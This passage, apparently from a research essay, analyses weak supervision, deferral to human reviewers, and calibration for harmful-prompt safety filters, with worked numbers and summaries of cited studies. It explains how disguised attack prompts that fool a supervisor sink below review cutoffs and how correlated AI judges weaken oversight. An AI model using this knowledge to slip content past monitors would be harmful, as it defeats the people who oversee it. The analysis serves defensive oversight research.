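If the reviewer misses more than half of the harmful prompts, 1 − 2ρ₊ is negative, and each harmful prompt that the reader catches lowers the reader's score on average. This is a problem for a filter when attackers disguise their prompts, because the better the reader is at seeing through a disguise that fools the reviewer, the less asking the reader appears to help.

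### When the reader is also the reviewer

Small teams often have the same people label the training data and handle the difficult cases. If the recorded label is the answer of the person who would handle the case, that person's measured accuracy is 100% on every prompt. No model can beat that, so the system always defers, even if the person is barely better than chance.

Charging for deferral doesn't repair this. With a price of c, the system keeps a prompt only if the model's measured accuracy is above 1 − c:

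max(η̄, 1 − η̄) > 1 − c

This is Chow's rule applied to the noisy posterior, and it no longer depends on the reader's true accuracy. As with abstention, the system defers every case once a symmetric flip rate exceeds c.

More often, the reader and the reviewer are different people who share some mistakes because they had the same training or follow the same guidelines. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time on a prompt, whichever label is correct, and their mistakes have correlation r. By the earlier formula for two reviewers, they agree with probability 1 − 0.32(1 − r). A model whose answers don't depend on the reviewer's mistakes still scores 0.2 + 0.6 times its true accuracy.

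| Correlation of mistakes | Reader's measured accuracy (true: 80%) | True accuracy above which the system trusts the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 84% | none: it defers every prompt |
| 1 | 100% | none: it defers every prompt |

At a correlation of 0.25, the system defers to a person who is right 80% of the time instead of using a model that is right 92% of the time. Above 0.375, it would defer even if the model never made a mistake.

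A disguise can have this effect even if the two people's mistakes are independent for any given prompt. Suppose it fools the reviewer and the reader 90% of the time each. They then agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are nearly always wrong. A model that correctly answers "harmful" matches the labels 10% of the time.

The bias changes direction if the model is the one that shares the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the model perfectly imitates a fixed reviewer who is right on 80% of prompts. It scores 100% against the reviewer's labels. An expert who is right on 95% of prompts, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewer's, scores 77%, so the system never asks the expert. In a weak-to-strong setting, both biases are probably present, and the noisy labels don't show which is larger. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) say in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that an expert's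 reliability can only be assessed against a consistent source of truth.

### Methods that still need correct labels

Much of the work on deferral tries to reduce the number of expert answers needed, but assumes that the correct labels are available. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs, with correct labels for every image but human answers for only 5,000 of them. They trained a model to predict where a typical annotator errs and used its predictions in place of the missing human answers. The annotator was right on 95.2% of images and the combined system on 96.3%. The system answered about half of the images itself, with 99.2% accuracy on those. An alternative that estimated the classifier's and the annotator's confidence separately and then compared them reached only 95.1%.

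*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) presents a method that works with as few as two examples per class from each expert. But each example includes the correct label, and the method also trains on a full set of correct labels.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) goes further by correcting the expert's answers. A forecaster who always predicts temperatures that are too high is useful once the system has learned to subtract the bias. On four streams of test data, the method had lower total loss than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged. It can learn the correction because the true outcome arrives after every round, as it does with the weather, whereas a company that lets a harmful prompt through may never find out that it was harmful.

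The usual experiments also can't show the worst failure, in which the expert makes the same mistakes as the reviewer who labeled the training data. According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), most researchers simulate experts by adding noise to the labels of established datasets, for example by making an expert perfect on some classes and random on the rest. If the system trains on the original labels, the experiment has no fallible reviewer whose mistakes the expert could share.

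### Closed pipelines

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies the case where the same fallible people supply the labels and receive the deferred items. The simplest version of the system combines the answers of the classifier and several people into a weighted vote and treats the result as the correct label. It then raises the weight of everyone who agreed with the vote and lowers everyone else's.

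They prove that this can preserve the majority's bias. Suppose 80% of the people are always right about group B but right only half the time about group A, and the reverse is true of the other 20%. A randomly chosen person is then right 90% of the time on B and 60% on A. If the system starts by choosing people at random, further training on its own votes doesn't narrow the 30-point gap.

Their remedy is to set the starting weights using outside information about who is likely to be good at what. For example, a moderator who writes in the dialect of a post starts with more weight on posts in that dialect. The starting weights can be rough, but not badly wrong. Training is guaranteed to discover a good moderator whom the starting weights undervalued only if accurate people hold more than half of the initial weight for that kind of post.

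In one simulation, each of two experts was always right on one cluster of points and right 20% of the time on the other. In the run that Keswani and colleagues describe, accuracy reached 92% when the starting weights only mildly favoured the more accurate expert for each cluster (0.6 against 0.4), compared with 60% when the weights were equal. A variant that phased out the starting weights never got much above 75%.

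The gain was smaller in a test on about 25,000 Twitter posts with 40 simulated moderators. When the starting weights identified two suitable moderators per dialect, the two variants reached 82% and 83%, against 79% for a randomly chosen committee of five. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between repetitions. (The paper reports the higher accuracy for the dialect that three quarters of the moderators were worse at, so the names of the two groups may be swapped.)

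### Consensus labels from several annotators

Another line of work replaces the missing truth with a consensus. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, present LECOMH as the first method for combining human and model decisions that trains only on several noisy labels per item. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on one randomly chosen label per image, using techniques designed for noisy labels.
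2. Combine the classifier's predictions with all the annotators' labels into a consensus label, using an existing method called CROWDLAB, and drop the images where its confidence is low.
3. Treat the consensus as the truth, and train a selector that decides how many people to ask about each image, with a charge for each answer.

In LECOMH, the classifier always contributes to the final answer. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) presents LECODU, which can also leave the decision entirely to people.

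The second step works remarkably well on small photographs. This is how often the consensus was correct on the training images:

| Labels | Majority vote | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Real human labels | 91% | 98% |
| 20% artificial noise | 94% | 99% |
| 40% artificial noise | 79% | 98% |
| 50% artificial noise | 69% | 98% |

The classifier seems to account for most of the improvement. Even after training on labels that were wrong half the time, it classified 95.9% of clean test images correctly, presumably because the right class was still the most common label on most images. Ignoring the noise works when this condition holds. It may not hold for disguised prompts, and then the classifier would add the reviewers' shared mistakes to the consensus.

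When 30% or more of the human answers were wrong, the methods that defer to a single person lost accuracy as they sent more images to people, so they did best when they never deferred. That is the right outcome when the classifier is so much more accurate than the people. LECODU did better than these methods, and its accuracy generally peaked at 2,000 to 4,000 human answers per 10,000 images. LECODU assumes that all annotators are equally good and picks among them at random.

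*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and introduces CL2DC, which learns which person to ask. Its training objective sets a minimum share of items that the classifier must handle alone, because without that minimum the system involves a person almost every time. The paper attributes that frequent involvement to the usual assumption that experts are more accurate than the classifier.

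The consensus labels could push in the same direction, because the people the system evaluates helped make them. Suppose three annotators are each wrong on 20% of items, independently, and a majority vote sets the label. Each annotator agrees with the label 84% of the time. An equally accurate outsider agrees with it 74% of the time, and a model with independent mistakes would need to be right 93% of the time to match the annotators' score. CROWDLAB also uses the classifier's predictions to set the labels, which raises the classifier's score too, so the net effect isn't obvious. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

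Setting a minimum share for the classifier is a practical solution, since a company usually knows how many prompts its staff can read. It replaces the unknown margin with a ranking of items by the reader's advantage, which is reliable only under the conditions given earlier. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same paper reports accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage:

| Dataset | Experts | CL2DC | Best rival |
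|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | simulated | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| Skin lesions | simulated | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Colon tissue slides | three pathologists | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| Chest X-rays | three human experts | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Mouse bone images | eight annotators | 85.3% | 82.5% |

The largest gain is on simulated experts with sharply different specialities, while the gains with real annotators are 1 to 3 points.

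*L2CU* (2026) aims to adapt to each annotator's biases and improve the joint decision, without trying to recover clean labels. This suits a company that wants its model to compensate for a particular reader's habits. The company would still need some evidence about the truth to check whether the joint decisions are correct.

### Checking the disagreements

For two classes, the company can get that evidence with few clean labels. Only the prompts on which the model and the reader disagree affect the comparison, so it can use its clean labels there. Suppose they disagree on 10% of a large group of prompts. With 100 clean labels on randomly chosen disagreements, the estimate of the reader's advantage has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with about 3 points if the labels were on prompts chosen at random from the whole group. The estimate is on the clean scale, so the company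 can compare it directly with the price of deferral.

For this to work, the reader has to answer a random sample of prompts, including some that the system would have kept. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) warns that a system may not generalise if its data come from non-random assignments. It also points out that if all n fraud analysts on a team reviewed every deferred case, the team could handle only 1/n as many cases, so a sample is the realistic option. The clean labels must come from someone with better information than either the reader or the reviewer, such as an investigator who can check what the account did next.

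## What overseers can and cannot do with a student's confidence

A company that trains its student on a weak supervisor's labels gets one score for each prompt. It will want to use that score for several purposes, seven of which are in the table. A use survives a kind of noise if the company gets the right result without correcting for that noise, assuming the student has learned η̄ accurately.

| Use | Threshold it needs | Noise it survives | Direction of the error otherwise | Evidence that would repair it |
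|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the student's answer | η = ½ | Symmetric, below ½ on every item | Towards the label that the supervisor overuses | Clean labels on scores near the cut-off |
| Ranking items for a fixed review budget | None, only the order of η | Order-preserving | Items that fool the supervisor sink down the list | Clean labels on a random sample of unread items |
| Approving automatically above a confidence level | A low η, such as 0.05 | None in general | Too few approvals under symmetric noise, too many if the supervisor misses harm | A clean audit of approved items |
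| Escalating below a confidence level | The point where the reader becomes more accurate than the student | Symmetric and independent of both parties' mistakes, if reading is free | Towards whichever party shares the supervisor's mistakes | Clean labels where reader and student disagree |
| Raising an alarm at a low probability of serious harm | A very low η, such as 0.01 | None in general | Constant alarms under symmetric noise, silence if the supervisor misses harm | Many clean labels, including on items that raised no alarm |
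| Choosing which labels to train on next | A high chance that the label is right, such as 0.9 | One constant symmetric rate, if the number of labels is fixed | Keeps the mistakes that the supervisor makes reliably | Clean labels from the same task |
| Quoting an error rate in a safety report | None, only the average clean error | None | Too high if mistakes are independent, too low if student and supervisor share them | A random clean sample |

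Taking the student's answer and ranking prompts for readers require the least from the labels, but both can still fail on disguised prompts. If the supervisor usually misses a disguise, the student's answer is wrong and the prompt falls to the bottom of the ranking, where readers who can check only a fixed number of prompts never reach it. Overseers can guard against this by using a small share of the readings on random prompts from below the cutoff. A company that reads 1,000 prompts a day could use 50 of those readings this way and collect 3,000 clean labels in two months, if the readers judge correctly.

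An alarm for rare, serious harm is much harder to get right. Suppose the company wants to alert its security team whenever a prompt has at least a 1% chance of being part of a serious attack. If the supervisor flips 1% of labels in each direction, the lowest possible η̄ is 0.01, so every prompt sets off the alarm. If the supervisor never flags a harmless prompt but misses 90% of the attacks, η̄ is a tenth of η, and the alarm doesn't go off until the true probability reaches 10%. Checking for missed attacks also takes many clean labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the prompts that don't set off the alarm are attacks, the company needs about 3,000 clean labels for such prompts, with no attack among them.

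### How weak supervisors err

The conditions in the table are assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that AI supervisors often break them.

The student's answer to an item is right only if the correct label is the most common one for that item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best single model scored 90.5% on its legal multiple-choice questions, while a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a company drew its labels at random from these 15 models, a student that perfectly learned the most common label for each question would score about 84%, no matter how many labels it got.

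The same pattern appears on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

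These percentages don't apply to yes-or-no labels, which have only one wrong answer. For such labels, what matters is whether two models err on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that covers this case. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For two equally accurate models that give yes-or-no answers, it equals the correlation of mistakes in the earlier tables. Among 130 models, this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

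*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who call an event likely are both wrong in the same direction when it doesn't happen. But if labellers' mistakes had a correlation near 0.77, estimating noise from their disagreement would give far too low a figure. Two labellers who each err on 20% of prompts would disagree on only 7% of them, and the formula for independent labellers would give a flip rate of 4% instead of 20%. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimate would be 15%.

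A supervisor's training data can also make its mistakes systematic. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may tell them apart by the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses this for a regression problem in which a minority of items break the usual pattern. If that minority is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the student's, a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. A safety filter is likely to have this problem when harmful content is disguised in new ways.

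### Error rates measured by a weaker judge

Shared mistakes distort a reported error rate in a predictable direction. When Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the truth, they overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that model and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. So when a weak supervisor grades a stronger student, the student should look worse than it is.

Training a student on its supervisor's labels can lower its measured error rate while raising its true one. Suppose a supervisor answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and a student answers 95% correctly, including all of those 80%. On the 5% that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Graded against the supervisor's answers, the student scores 83%. If the student is then trained until it copies the supervisor exactly, a safety report based on those grades would show its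 error rate falling from 17% to zero, when it had actually risen from 5% to 20%.

Weak labels can still be useful for measurement if the company understands how they go wrong. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies calibration within many groups at once and finds that weak labels can replace clean ones when the assumed noise model is well specified. If the same supervisor trains and grades a student, that model would have to include the mistakes they share, which are hard to measure without clean labels.

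### When the supervisor is confidently wrong

The earlier result that symmetric noise never makes a student overconfident holds only if the flip rate is below one half on every prompt. When a disguise fools the supervisor more than half the time, the student becomes confident in the wrong answer, and its confidence grows with how reliably the disguise works.

The student's average calibration can hide this. Imagine a supervisor that wrongly flags 5% of plainly harmless prompts and misses 95% of disguised attacks. The student gives both kinds a 5% chance of being harmful, so it is 95% confident that each prompt is harmless:

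| Attacks among these prompts | Student's confidence in "harmless" | Prompts that are really harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 95% | 70% |

If attacks are rare, the student looks underconfident, and a company that checked the student's calibration on last month's traffic might loosen the cut-off. Once the disguise becomes common, the same score is far too confident. In every row, the student is completely wrong about the attacks, and no cut-off separates them from the harmless prompts.

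Asking supervisors how sure they are doesn't reliably find these cases. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people checking an AI agent's work. They often reported high confidence after missing a silent defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a human supervisor's flip rate can change from one task to the next.

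### How much calibration a student inherits

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to tie the student's calibration to its supervisor's. With two classes, their bound comes to:

|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The bound is loose. If the supervisor gives 0.70 wherever the student gives 0.76, D is about 0.01, and the two calibration errors can differ by up to 10 percentage points. At D = 0.1, they can differ by up to 31 points.

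The theorem also can't be right in general. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful and the supervisor gives every prompt a probability of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. A student gives every harmful prompt 0.51 and every harmless one 0.49. D is about 0.0002, so the theorem's upper bound on the student's calibration error is 1.4 points. But all the prompts at 0.51 are harmful and none of those at 0.49 are, so the error is 49 points.

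The inequality does hold if we replace calibration error with the average distance between a model's probability and η. In the example, that distance is 0.50 for the supervisor and 0.49 for the student. This version is more relevant to thresholds because thresholds are cut-offs on η. It means that if a student's probabilities stay close to the supervisor's, they are about as far from η as the supervisor's are.

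Yao and colleagues tested students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, all small by current standards, on choosing the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They scored the answers against human preferences. Three patterns stood out:

- Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors.
- As the supervisor's size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose.
- With more rounds of training on the weak labels, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's.

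Pythia-70M, the smallest model in its family, was the least accurate and the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 4.9 points. A larger student that copied it therefore became better calibrated and less accurate. GPT-2-XL trained for so long that it became less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base, which had an accuracy of 91%.

So a more capable student isn't necessarily better calibrated, at least among these models. Calibration error also has no sign, so a company that knows only that its student is off by 5 points can't tell whether to raise or lower its cut-off.

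### Using confidence to choose training labels

The student's confidence can also be used in training, as in the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues added in 2023. This loss trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, usually in equal parts. The student's answer is "positive" if its probability for that class exceeds a threshold t and "negative" otherwise. Burns and colleagues chose t for each batch so that half of the student's probabilities were above it. This rule is reasonable when the classes are balanced, as in their tasks, but if 1% of prompts are harmful, it would push the student towards calling half of all prompts harmful.

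With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the student recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap on language tasks without the confidence loss and nearly 80% with it. Later results were less consistent. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), a student trained with the loss and a GPT-2 supervisor scored 62.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, below the supervisor's 64.9%.

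Lang and colleagues propose to use the supervisor only when the student needs it:

1. Train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using questions with correct answers.
2. If it gives itself more than an 80% chance of knowing, train it on its own answer.
3. Otherwise, train it on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

The table gives test accuracy for a student with 14 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.8 billion.

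| Benchmark | Supervisor | Student, ordinary weak training | Student, selective training | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The gain over ordinary weak training was about 2.5 points on each benchmark, and between 3 and 5 points with GPT-2 as the supervisor. Most of the gain came from predicting what the student has learned.

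However, the student used ground-truth answers, not weak labels, to learn to predict what it knows. Those answers came from ARC, a different set of science questions. On SciQ, the student's score was then higher for a question it knew than for one it didn't 89% of the time. The figure was 80% on CosmosQA and 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, which is slightly worse than chance. These figures measure only ranking, so they don't show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of knowing the answer.

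*Trust Functions* looks for evidence inside the supervisor instead. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is right, again using correct answers from a labelled source. The company then keeps a fixed number of the most trusted labels. Here are the results for a 14-billion-parameter student and a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Labels used for training | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
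|---|---|---|
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Weak labels on which the supervisor was most confident | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Weak labels that the trained network trusted most | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

The supervisor's own confidence was no better than random choice here, although it helped some smaller students. The trained network outperformed correct labels on chess, partly because some moves marked as wrong in the dataset are strong.

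If the company doesn't know how many labels to keep, it can set a threshold with clean labels, as described earlier. *Trust Functions* gives an example with a target of at most 10% wrong labels, where the threshold was 0.895 and only 16.1% of the labels passed. The trust scores transferred well between sets of questions in the same format but less well between formats. The network also tended to give easier puzzles higher scores. For a safety filter, that could mean discarding the supervisor's labels on the difficult, disguised prompts the student most needs to learn about.

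Liu, Dong and Lei try to correct systematic errors without extra labels by retraining the student on the items where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They report consistent gains across ten pairs of models. This makes sense if the student's confident answers are mostly right. But if a disguise has made the student confidently wrong, retraining on those items would reinforce the mistake.

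Choosing between whole supervisors runs into the same difficulty. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the error they all share, which affects how much weight each supervisor should get. Knowing each supervisor's accuracy isn't enough either. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same mean squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in another. But the number of clean labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. Like Li and Cai's other results, this one assumes linear students and squared error.

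### AI judges that escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a system in which a cheap language model picks the better of two texts and passes the comparison to a stronger model when it isn't confident. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains. The system sets the confidence cut-offs using a sample of comparisons that people have already judged.

On a summarisation dataset, Jung and colleagues aimed for a 90% chance of reaching at least 90% agreement with human annotators. Their system reached that level of agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and judged 55.7% of the comparisons. GPT-4 alone, with its confidence treated as calibrated, reached it in only 42% of the splits. GPT-4's probabilities were too high, with an average calibration error of 22 points on a benchmark of chatbot answers. They reduced this error to 9.5 points by showing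 the model examples from several annotators in turn, so that it simulated each one, and measuring how much the simulated annotators agreed.

The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, not truth. If the question is which summary people prefer, the two may be the same. If the question is whether a prompt is harmful, the annotators' majority is another noisy label. Suppose the system disagrees with the annotators on 10% of the prompts it settles, and the annotators are wrong on 10% of those prompts. The system's true error rate could then be from zero to 20%. It is zero if every disagreement is the annotators' mistake, and 20% if the system repeats all of their mistakes and is also wrong wherever it disagrees with them.

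Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested escalation to people in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI system and human raters checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. The AI searched the web and answered 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. On its own, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the raters. Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

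On those 280 sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, which is why escalating helped. But the AI was still wrong on about 8% of the sentences it settled alone. Those roughly 125 errors never reached a rater, so better raters could reduce only the about 80 errors on the escalated sentences.

Jain and colleagues offer no guarantee. They measured accuracy against "golden" labels from high-quality human raters, so here too a correct answer means agreement with people, although facts are easier to check than intentions. They chose the cut-off of 0.62 by comparing accuracies on the same sentences, so the 89.3% accuracy is slightly optimistic. A range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

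How the company presents an escalated prompt affects whether the reader's mistakes are independent. Showing raters the AI's judgement together with its reasoning or confidence made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, without lowering it when the AI was wrong. With evidence and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

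### The objection from pretraining

One defense of weak supervision is that the theorems assume the student learns only from noisy labels, whereas a large model has already been pretrained on a great deal of text. The model may therefore have its own well-calibrated estimate of η, in which case the labels only need to specify which question to answer. This is compatible with the theorems, because pretraining would supply the further evidence that the labels lack.

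Some results support the objection. Goel and colleagues compared a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels with the same student trained on correct labels. The weakly supervised student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the other student got right, so it wasn't simply copying the supervisor. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the other student got wrong, which suggests that it also learned something new from the supervisor. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

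However, getting the answer right requires only the threshold at one half, and the evidence for calibrated probabilities is weaker. Yao and colleagues' larger students were worse calibrated, and GPT-4 was overconfident when judging what people prefer. The methods that produced useful confidence scores, by Lang and colleagues and in *Trust Functions*, needed a source of correct answers. Pretraining data are also biased. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a regression model in which both the original training data and the weak labels are biased, and concludes that mixing the two generally doesn't give an estimator that converges to the truth.

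A direct test would vary only the label noise. Researchers could take items with a known η, flip 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels, and train the same student on each version. For new items with η = 0.9, a student that relies on its pretraining should give about 0.9 each time, while one that has learned the noisy posterior should give 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74. Training for longer would show whether an initially good estimate drifts towards the labels, as accuracy did in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

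Randomly flipped labels are the easy case, because a pretrained model can probably recognise many of them as mistakes. A harder test would use disguises that fool the supervisor most of the time, and would need clean labels to score the student. It should also check calibration at the thresholds the company uses, because a student could be well calibrated near one half and still be badly wrong about which prompts have a 1% chance of causing serious harm.
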